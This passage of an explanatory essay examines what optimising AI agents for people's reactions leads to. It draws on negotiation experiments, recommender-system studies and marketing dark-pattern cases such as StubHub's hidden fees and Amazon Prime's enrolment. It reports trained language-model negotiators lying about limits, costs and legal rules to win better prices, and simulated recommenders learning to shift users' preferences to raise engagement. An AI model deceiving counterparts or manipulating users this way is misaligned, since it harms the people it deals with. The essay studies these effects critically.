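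GPT-5.2 rated the trained side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant an outright lie about its limit and 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone. The table shows how training changed honesty and prices, with prices given as a share of the surplus. CISPO is a training algorithm similar to GRPO.

| Trained side | Algorithm | Change in price | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
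| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

All four models got better prices, and GPT-5.2 rated them less honest than before. The CISPO seller's deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, but its average price rose to slightly above the buyer's limit. The buyer went from gaining 63% of the surplus on average to taking a small loss.

These results support the critics of reaction rewards, but the honesty scores are hard to interpret. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the trained models' messages stayed bland while their offers became more extreme. In one sale of salt, the seller's limit was $4.52 and the buyer's was $6.17. The trained seller opened at $7.00 with a message about wanting "a mutually agreeable deal". They settled on $6.50 in the next round, and GPT-5.2 gave the seller 0 for honesty. Since the opening message made no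 claim about the seller's limit, either the seller lied in the second round or GPT-5.2 counted the high price itself as a lie.

In some tests, the ratings also moved by about 0.1 for opponents that hadn't been trained, perhaps because the conversations around them had changed. The declines in the table are several times larger, so they probably reflect a real change in the trained models' behaviour. It is less clear how much of that change was false statements and how much was aggressive pricing.

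When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself, bargaining over a kilogram of rice, failed deals lost up to 14% of the available surplus in some tests. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't explain these losses, because the seller's limit was never above $2.10 and the buyer's was never below it, so a price of $2.10 would always have worked.

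### How existing models bargain

Tests of commercially available models show how they behave when instructed to pursue profit. They can't show what training on profit would do, because the researchers didn't train the models.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five such models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When one side knew both limits, its honesty score averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, meaning it often made misleading claims. This didn't help it much. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that knew both limits got only 29% of the surplus, because it tended to give in to the uninformed buyer's low offers.

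*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had models negotiate cases from a business-school course. In a property sale, GPT-5 got 60% of the surplus against students who had just taken the course. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students did about as well as GPT-5.

Zhu and colleagues had a language model check what the negotiators said against their private instructions. It found about 0.40 lies per message from Gemini 3 Pro, 0.34 from GPT-5.2 and 0.11 from Grok 4. Models often lied more when price was the only issue. OpenAI's o4-mini-high told 0.06 lies per message in negotiations over several issues and 0.47 in one over price alone. The researchers suggest that negotiators in price-only negotiations rely more on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or rival quotes.

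Models that lied more than their opponents got more of the surplus, but the association was modest. Each one-unit increase in the difference between the two sides' lie rates was associated with 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. If one unit means one extra lie per message, the difference in lie rates between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would correspond to less than one percentage point. Lying may not have caused the gain, since models that lie may also be tougher in other ways.

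How much a model lies in a negotiation may be a poor predictor of how much it lies elsewhere. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in several settings and ranked them by how manipulative they were in each. The rankings from different settings were almost uncorrelated (0.055 on average across five settings).

In the bargaining game, two models divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them. If both valued the tokens at 50 and said so, each would get 50, but one that lied and claimed 150 would get 75. A penalty for false claims changed the models' behaviour most, with more than twice the effect of instructions to be honest or permission to manipulate. Llama, however, barely responded to the penalty.

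In a sales task where a buyer asked factual questions about a product, the product's quality mattered most. A seller can answer truthfully about a good product and still make the sale, but may lose it by being truthful about a defective one. However, Zaman and colleagues applied the bargaining penalty automatically, whereas a real customer often can't tell that a claim is false.

### When bluffing becomes deception

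Supporters of these rewards can reply that much of this is ordinary hard bargaining. A low opening bid isn't a lie, and nobody has to reveal their limit. Even a false "final offer" is widely accepted. The American Bar Association's rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to others, but a comment on the rules ordinarily exempts statements about what settlement would be acceptable. Other negotiators expect these bluffs and can test them by refusing to change their offer.

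By that standard, the trained buyer's claim that it could go no higher than $30 was probably an acceptable bluff. Anthropic's stricter rule that Claude should be honest with the other side would seem to forbid it, because the buyer knew the claim was false. The buyer could instead have offered $30 and declined to discuss its budget. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether that would have worked as well, but the buyer could still have opened with a low bid and conceded slowly.

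The defence is much weaker when a negotiator invents facts. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread that it could have sold elsewhere for $1.32. It bluffed about its limit, saying that it couldn't go below $2.30. But it also said that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", although its instructions gave no such costs. In *PieArena*, Gemini 3 Pro, playing a recruiter, told a candidate that the company's lawyers prohibited splitting the job between two locations. Its instructions allowed this, subject to legal review and a later start date. A candidate who believed the claim might have given up something the employer could have offered.

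Zhu and colleagues count both a false final offer and an invented legal rule as lies, so their lie rates can't show how often models go beyond conventional bluffing. A better measure would separate claims about what a negotiator will accept from claims about costs, rival offers, laws or the product. It would also consider who is on the other side, since a professional buyer knows to discount a "final offer" that someone chatting with a polite sales agent may take literally.

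A reward based only on surplus doesn't reflect these distinctions. If the software company's agent raises the licence price from $10,000 to $11,000, its share of the surplus rises from 50% to 75%. The agent earns the same reward whether it held out patiently, made a false final offer or invented a rival customer. The customer can punish greed by walking away, as the sellers did when the trained buyer's bids were too low, but a customer who believes the invented rival is real is more likely to pay.

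## What recommender systems show about optimising for people's reactions

Most of the training experiments so far used language models as the audience. Social media platforms have optimised for the reactions of real people for well over a decade, and they now have billions of users. Their recommender systems choose and order the posts in each user's feed, and learn from clicks, likes, comments and shares. Unlike the outreach agent, a recommender doesn't write anything, but evidence from these systems can help show whether real audiences reward what simulated ones did, and how writers adapt when reactions decide how many people see their work.

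### How a platform ranks a feed

When a user opens the app, a model predicts how likely that user is to react to each available post in various ways. The program multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_k p_k$$

In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula for ranking posts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. If the weights reported in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, are right, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75.

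Suppose there are two posts about a new bus route. One explains the timetable, and the other insults the people who asked for the route. Using only the first three weights, with a retweet worth 1, the scores might be:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.124 |
| Insult | 3% | 1% | 2% | 0.565 |

The insult scores more than four times as high, even though the user is less likely to like or retweet it. As with Nylas's reply rate, an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. Twitter, now called X, released newer code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. A more powerful model now makes the predictions, but X still ranks posts by a weighted combination of them.

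Platforms also optimise more slowly, by testing changes to the formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Engineers typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. They may also compare users who received a team's changes with users who didn't, over 6 to 12 months. So even if the formula is based only on the next reaction, engineers who keep the changes that increase activity are also selecting for whatever brings people back.

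### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. The new formula weighted comments and reshares heavily. The whistleblower Frances Haugen later disclosed documents describing what Facebook's staff found.

Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that publishers and political parties were "reorienting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism". Such posts got many comments and reactions, which helped them reach more people. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. The articles that spread included junk science and disgusting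 pictures.

In April 2019 a Facebook team reported on a research trip to the European Union. Politicians there had said that the change made politics worse, and Polish parties described a "social civil war" online (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Some parties said they had changed their policy positions as well as their tone. Many parties, "including those that have shifted to the negative", worried about the long-term effects on democracy, according to an internal report quoted in the Journal's article (U.S. Congress, 2021).

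These parties had a reason to blame Facebook for their own choices. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reported the company's reply that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. That may be true, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that writers changed their posts to get more reactions. Evidence from outside the company is suggestive at best. One study found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, but the researchers said it was difficult to know why (Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*).

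A party's social media team was in much the same position as the outreach agent. It could try different posts, see which got reactions and write more like them, and its reward depended on the voters it was trying to win over. Other writers cared even less about their audience. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that many of the most popular Facebook pages for African American, Christian and Native American users were run from outside the United States, mainly from Kosovo and Macedonia. The people running them mainly copied posts that had already done well.

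Facebook eventually changed the reward for political posts. In 2021 it stopped promoting them on the basis of predicted comments and shares.

### What people react to and what they want

A post can get many reactions because people value it or because they can't resist answering it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown in February 2023 and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

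The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet picked by the algorithm would be angrier than a random recent one about 63% of the time. The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and the political ones left readers feeling worse about their opponents.

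Users valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall than those in a plain list of recent posts (by 0.06 standard deviations), but valued its political tweets less (by 0.18). Other experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So people rewarded political posts that they said they didn't want. For everything else, the algorithm seems to have served them about as well as the plain list, or a little better.

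Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed tweets from the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want therefore removes some of the anger and partisanship, but may also show them less from people they disagree with. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side. But they had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and half of those came from the engagement algorithm.

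### What platforms gained from other signals

Platforms have commercial reasons to consider more than engagement. Many participants in the workshop described in Cunningham and colleagues' report had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be lower quality, especially on politics and health. Platforms that gave more weight to quality often kept more users in the long run.

YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than that of users without the change. Facebook removed some quality terms, including one that penalised clickbait, from the ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

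In both cases, an ordinary two-week test would have favoured the worse feed. Both support the claim that later consequences can correct a reward, although the correction took three months in one case and somewhere between one month and two years in the other. It also required a platform that people visit repeatedly.

Some platforms ask users questions about individual posts, such as "Is this post worth your time?", and train a model to predict the answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used these predictions to rank political posts and reduced views of misinformation by 12%. The predictions are rough, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The choice of question also matters. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

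Another useful signal is whether a post appeals to people who usually disagree. In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be more helpful and respectful. A sales team could similarly give less weight to replies from one unusually responsive group, which might reduce the reward for targeting the 2% of people who are gullible.

Most of this evidence comes from platform employees' accounts and leaked documents, and its measure of success is whether people keep using the platform. Continued use is a better sign of what users want than clicks are, but people can return every day to something they wish they used less. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the 2018 change and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months.

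### Exploiting tastes or changing them

Critics of recommenders make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that ranking by engagement favours posts that exploit tastes people already have, such as a weakness for insults. Milli and colleagues' results support this, at least for politics. The second is that a recommender can learn to change people so that they are easier to satisfy or predict. Krueger and colleagues raised this possibility with their simulated news service.

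Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it recommends something it wouldn't have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions.

A test of the idea used five simulated users, who each received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each post from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

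A recommender that optimises only for the next click should show this user only left-wing posts, for an average of 12 clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing posts are enough to push the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post to the 75% limit. Those eight posts would get only 0.8 clicks on average, but the 22 left-wing posts after them would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward from each choice. It learned much the same strategy. With left-wing and right-wing users, it first worked out which side the user was on, then showed mostly posts from the other side, then returned to the user's own. It didn't do this with the centrist, because nothing it showed them changed their clicks. The strategy did only slightly better than a simple rule that recommended at random for the first ten posts, then stuck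 with the most successful source.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a similar effect with a different model of users. Their simulated users tended to adopt tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy, and people with certain tastes chose more predictably. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one that maximised engagement over ten rounds. They also trained a long-term version with a more cautious reward:

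$$\text{engagement now} + \text{value by initial tastes} + \text{value by natural tastes}$$

Here "natural tastes" means the tastes the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The table shows how the recommenders scored on each part.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
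| Long-term, cautious reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up with posts they would have found worthless when they started. The cautious reward largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, which left the cautious recommender behind even the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a platform might not accept it.

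The short-sighted recommender also changed users' tastes, though less. It had no incentive to plan the change, so a shift in tastes alone doesn't show that a recommender learned to cause it.

Both results depend on how the researchers designed their simulated users. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would manipulate preferences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that opposing views make people more partisan. They based that rule on research with real people, but when field experiments showed people more opposing content, polarisation rose in some and fell in others. The simulations are good evidence that a learning algorithm will find and use such an effect if it exists, but they provide little evidence about how often it exists or how large it is.

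### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace engagement-ranked feeds with largely chronological ones for some Facebook and Instagram users for three months. Average time on Facebook fell by 20% and on Instagram by 10%, but the researchers detected no change in political attitudes or in affective polarisation (dislike of the other party). Researchers also found no effect on polarisation in related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources.

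These large experiments on real people count against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking makes users much more hostile, but there are several reasons not to read more into them. The ranked feeds already penalised low-quality posts, and switching to a chronological feed increased the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook. Participants also kept reading posts by publishers and parties who were still writing for the algorithm, so the experiments couldn't measure the effect of writers adapting to it.

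For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved political opinions to the right. For example, 25.2% of those who switched came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21.

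Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. A small sample doesn't explain the difference, because this part of the experiment had about three times as many people as the part that switched the algorithm on. The algorithm had led people to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after they stopped using it. The 2020 experiments, which only switched the algorithm off, would have missed an effect like this. However, Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence.

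This experiment is the best evidence here that a real feed changes people in a lasting way. It isn't evidence of tampering, because nobody tested whether the new opinions made users more predictable or more engaged. The algorithm may have favoured conservative posts because they got more reactions or because of how X's owner wanted the platform to work. Like the Meta studies, the experiment found no effect on affective polarisation.

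*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the algorithmic feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

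The effect on engagement was less clear. People liked and reposted a larger share of the posts they saw when their feeds were more hostile, and a smaller share when their feeds were less hostile, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a recommender rewarded for engagement would promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political posts.

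Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X during the 2024 election (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). For up to six months, a browser extension gave some users one of five alternative rankings, which, for example, promoted posts that appeal to both parties or added reliable news. On average, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes.

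So a less divisive feed can sometimes be at least as engaging, and honest or civil content need not get less engagement. But users of the alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations.

### From choosing posts to writing them

The outreach agent resembles the publishers who adapted to Facebook's formula more than it resembles the formula itself. A recommender can promote an outrageous post only if somebody has written one, whereas the agent writes its own messages and can write a different one for each recipient. It can also adapt faster than a party's press office.

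A writing agent could have larger effects on people than the small average effects found in feed experiments. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, hostile political posts made up about a tenth of the feed before the experiment, and strangers had written them for a general audience. An agent in a private conversation controls everything it says to the other person and can respond to each objection.

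Recommender systems provide weaker evidence about lying. The Twitter study measured anger and hostility, not accuracy, and a true report of an injustice can also make people angry. Facebook's researchers found misinformation unusually common among reshared posts, but this could have many causes, including who reshares most. Real audiences clearly reward some things they don't endorse, but these studies don't show whether they reward an invented customer or a fake deadline in a sales email.

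Measuring over a longer period helped YouTube see that tabloid videos were reducing watch time, but rewarding an agent over a longer period can also give it a reason to change what people want. An agent rewarded for the reply to a single email gains nothing by changing what the recipient will want next year. If the company instead rewards it for a customer's purchases over several years, misleading emails may no longer increase its reward, but this is the kind of long-term reward that led the simulated recommenders to reshape their users. A sales agent could earn that reward by keeping customers satisfied, or by making them dependent on the product and wary of its competitors.

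## What marketing experiments show about short-run and long-run reactions

Companies were choosing messages by people's reactions long before they had models to write them, usually through A/B tests. If the software company has two versions of its sign-up page, a program randomly shows each visitor one of them and counts how many people in each group sign up. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the page and not to the people. The company keeps the version with more sign-ups and tests it against a new one.

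Over many rounds, this testing is a slow form of outcome-only training carried out by people. Designers propose versions, much as a model drafts several emails, and the company keeps the one with the highest conversion rate. A page that gains 2% in each of 20 successive tests ends up with 49% more sign-ups, even if nobody can explain why the winning versions did better. The process can also favor misleading versions without anyone wanting to mislead visitors. A designer might try "No thanks" and "No thanks, I don't want free delivery" as labels for the link that declines an offer, and the company will keep the second if fewer people click it.

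People who design A/B tests can try only a few versions at a time, and they know what they wrote and can object to it. The tests may therefore understate what a model would find by trying thousands of messages. As evidence, they have the advantage of a real audience that is often spending its own money. Their results can also be used directly in training, as when AdLlama's reward model was trained on advertisers' tests of their own texts.

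### Misleading sign-up pages

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested what happens when a page makes it hard to say no. "Dark patterns" are designs that knowingly confuse or manipulate users, or make it hard to express what they want. The researchers asked 1,963 American adults to complete a survey about privacy, then offered them a plan that supposedly protected against identity theft.

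One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mildly manipulative version, which recommended accepting and put the refusal behind a button for other options. To refuse, people then had to select a statement that they didn't want to protect their data. A third group saw an aggressive version, which added a confusingly worded final question and pages of information about identity theft that people had to sit through before they could refuse.

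| Design | Share who signed up |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mildly manipulative | 25.8% |
| Aggressively manipulative | 41.9% |

The mild manipulative design more than doubled sign-ups, and the aggressive one nearly quadrupled them. Raising the price had no detectable effect on sign-ups among people who saw these designs, which suggests that many of them weren't weighing up the plan at all. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design.

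In a second experiment with almost 4,000 people, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were the most effective tactics. Messages urging people to act at once didn't raise sign-ups. If these results also hold for sales emails, an agent trained on replies might learn to hide the price, but a fake deadline might not get it more replies.

### Hidden fees

StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets, ran a similar test. It had included all fees in the prices it showed since January 2014. For about ten days in August 2015, half of its American visitors saw prices without its fee of about 15% until they reached the checkout page. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed the results for several million users.

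Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21% more than visitors who saw the full price from the start. They were 14% more likely to buy a ticket, and those who bought spent about 5% more, partly because they chose better seats. Many of them noticed the fee, and at the last step they were 45% less likely than the other group to complete the purchase. But so many more of them had reached that step that hiding the fee still brought in more money.

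Experience with the site only partly protected people. Hiding the fee raised spending by about 22% among people with no recorded visits and by 15% among those with at least ten.

StubHub already had some evidence that hidden fees sold more tickets. In 2012, when it hid fees by default, it showed full prices for 33 randomly chosen soccer matches out of 99. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, although the result was uncertain (p = 0.076). StubHub switched to full prices in 2014 anyway. After the 2015 test, it went back to hiding fees across the site.

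Other sellers may gain nothing by hiding fees until checkout. Blake and colleagues cite a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that did this with its surcharge for 3D films. More people began to buy tickets, but more also gave up when they saw the surcharge, and the two effects cancelled out.

### Headlines and fundraising emails

The same kind of testing can shape what people read. The website Upworthy routinely tried several headlines for a story and kept the one that drew the most clicks. Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 of these tests, with about 105,000 versions and 370 million views, in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it.

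About 1.5% of views led to a click, so one more negative word brought in roughly 3.5 extra clicks per 10,000 views. This effect would be too small to notice on a small site, but it would add up to about 130,000 clicks across all of Upworthy's tests.

This evidence is about tone, not deception. Sad words raised the click-through rate, fearful words lowered it, and angry words made no detectable difference, which doesn't fit the idea that outrage always gets more clicks.

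Political fundraising is closer to the outreach agent's job. Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations during the 2020 US election cycle. Some senders filled in the "from" field to make the email look like part of a conversation the recipient had already joined. The median active sender used deceptive tactics of this kind in 5% of its emails, and clickbait or pressure to open the email in 37%.

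Mathur and colleagues collected emails at several locations and found that senders were refining these tactics with A/B tests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tactics worked, because they couldn't see how many people opened the emails or gave money. But the senders could see those results and kept using the tactics.

Political campaigns email the same supporters for months and evidently still send some dishonest emails, so repeat contact doesn't guarantee honesty. One reason may be that many campaigns end on election day and have little need for supporters' trust afterward.

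### When people learn to ignore ads

At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found that showing more ads beside search results can raise revenue at first but lower it later, because people who keep seeing poor ads become less willing to click on any. They call this change ads blindness in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer wasn't enough to measure this, because the immediate effect of showing more ads varied over time, and even small variations could hide the effect of learning. The researchers therefore gave one group the changed ads for months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had experienced earlier.

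This method produces results only at the end, so the researchers added another comparison. Each day they showed the changed ads to a new random group of users for that day only. These users saw the same ads as the long-term group but weren't used to them, so the researchers could compare the two groups to track learning as it happened.

Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If clicking eventually falls by L, the fall after t days is approximately

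$$L\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau}),$$

where τ sets how slowly people learn. To see why this matters, suppose that extra ads bring 10% more clicks at first, that people eventually become 15% less willing to click, and that τ is 60 days.

| Days since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Total clicks compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +10% |
| 14 | 3.1% | +6.6% |
| 56 | 9.1% | 0% |
| 90 | 11.7% | −2.8% |
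| Eventually | 15% | −6.5% |

With these invented figures, a company that stopped the test after two weeks would keep the extra ads and lose money by doing so.

Google acted on its findings in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which ads appear to account for each ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), a paper on the same research, reports that ads blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. An ad that led to a disappointing page made people less likely to click on later ads.

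This is good evidence for reaction rewards, since a reward based on long-term clicks would have favoured better ads without anyone having to define a good ad. But Google's setting was unusually favourable, because people use its search engine repeatedly and Google can record whether they click.

Elsewhere, users seem to react only weakly to excessive advertising. In a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide 82% of the ads for some of them. Those users spent only 6% more time on the platform. A company that judged its ads by how long people stayed would have had little reason to remove many ads.

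Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that people who saw the aggressive design were angrier afterwards, and more of them abandoned the survey. A company that tracked anger as well as sales might therefore drop that design. But the mild design, though also dishonest, produced no comparable backlash, so the company could switch to it and still get more than twice as many sign-ups as with a plain choice.

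### What a longer test can miss

A long-run measure works only if the harm shows up in people's later behaviour and the company can trace that harm to the message that caused it. After a single cold email, the company usually has no later behaviour to measure.

The harm from one version of an email can also lower the results for the other. Suppose the company sends 10,000 honest emails and 10,000 misleading ones, which get 500 and 600 replies. People who feel cheated warn colleagues on the same mailing list, and the company loses 200 replies to later emails. The colleagues are equally likely to have received either version, so each group loses 100 replies. The misleading email still leads by 500 replies to 400, although it gained the company 100 replies and lost it 200.

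The company could avoid this by sending everyone in the same industry the same version. StubHub used the same idea in a 2012 test, showing every visitor to a given match the same kind of price. But this leaves far fewer units to compare, and even 99 matches weren't enough for a clear result.

StubHub's longer-term data doesn't show whether hiding fees did lasting damage. Over the following 12 months, buyers from the hidden-fee group were 3.3% less likely to stop using the site than buyers who had seen full prices. But StubHub hid fees from everyone after the test, so the two groups had different experiences for only about ten days of that year. The comparison can't show how many customers StubHub would have kept if it had gone on showing full prices. Ticketmaster also hid its fees, so an annoyed customer couldn't necessarily avoid them by going to a competitor.

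Customers also did not learn to allow for the fee. In the three months after the test, buyers who had already encountered hidden fees spent about as much as those seeing them for the first time. Google's searchers could simply ignore bad ads, whereas StubHub's customers had to estimate a fee for every ticket they considered. Blake and colleagues suspect that many found it easier to go to the checkout again to see the fee than to work it out themselves.

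Sellers reacted too once the whole site hid its fees. They listed more front-row tickets, and the share of listings with a round price before fees rose by about 5 percentage points. A test that randomly divides buyers can't measure such changes, because both groups choose from the same tickets.

Longer tests also reduce the number of tests a company can run. In a year, it can run 26 two-week tests one after another, but only four three-month ones. Google tried to get round this by building a model that predicts long-run effects from short-run measurements. But each long-term study supplied only one data point, so even Google had very little data. The model also didn't cover changes to the look of the page, which Hohnhold and colleagues found much harder to predict. Those changes matter most for manipulative sign-up pages.

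### Subscribers who don't know they have subscribed

A customer who hasn't noticed a charge can look like a loyal one. Amazon's Prime subscription, which includes fast delivery and video streaming, cost Americans $14.99 a month when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company in 2023. In its *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), the FTC accused Amazon of tricking millions of people into joining. During checkout, a prominent button labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" also enrolled shoppers in Prime, while they had to click a less noticeable link to decline. Amazon later settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It said it had always followed the law (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*).

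According to the complaint, Amazon judged the Prime organisation by its number of subscribers and a separate design organisation partly by how many customer frustrations it eliminated. The designers wanted a clearer page, but the Prime organisation opposed changes that reduced sign-ups.

According to the FTC, Amazon staff persuaded executives four times between 2018 and 2021 to try clearer designs. Subscriptions fell each time, and executives had the changes undone. In 2019 one executive allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon introduced a "No thanks" button and made the price easier to see, but reversed the changes after it became clear that Prime would miss its financial goals. An internal memo had already called the company's approach "short sighted" because its experiments concentrated on sign-ups and paid members.

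A longer test wouldn't necessarily have helped. According to another memo, people who had joined unknowingly could go through several billing cycles without using Prime. If someone takes six months to notice the charge, the misleading page earns $15 in a one-month test and $90 in a six-month test. The longer test makes the page look better because it counts more of the money taken from people who don't know they are paying.

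The cancellation process had a similar reward. Amazon measured the process's success by how many cancellations it prevented, the FTC alleges, and customers on a computer needed at least six clicks to cancel. Some customers who gave up on canceling used no Prime services in the next 30 days, but they still appeared in the data as customers Amazon had kept.

### Law as a delayed cost

Customers who never noticed the charge couldn't penalise Amazon, but a regulator eventually did. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting people's billing information before disclosing all of Prime's terms. Eight days later, the FTC announced a settlement in which Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolments and obstructed cancellations had affected 35 million people.

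The settlement equals a tenth of the $25 billion a year that Amazon was earning from Prime fees. If each of the 35 million people had paid for five unwanted months at $14.99 a month, Amazon would have collected about $2.6 billion, slightly more than it agreed to pay. The real average isn't public, and this estimate leaves out Amazon's costs and any extra shopping that Prime members did. Still, it suggests that the designs could have been profitable even after one of the largest settlements in the FTC's history.

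The penalty also came slowly. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) covers people who joined or tried to cancel from June 2019, more than six years before the settlement, and gives Amazon another 18 months to pay half of the penalty. The complaint alleges that Amazon had known about the problem since at least 2016. Consumer groups had highlighted the designs more than four years before the settlement, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). According to deceptive.design, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub over hidden fees and other tactics in August 2024. This was nine years after the test that had shown how well hidden fees worked.

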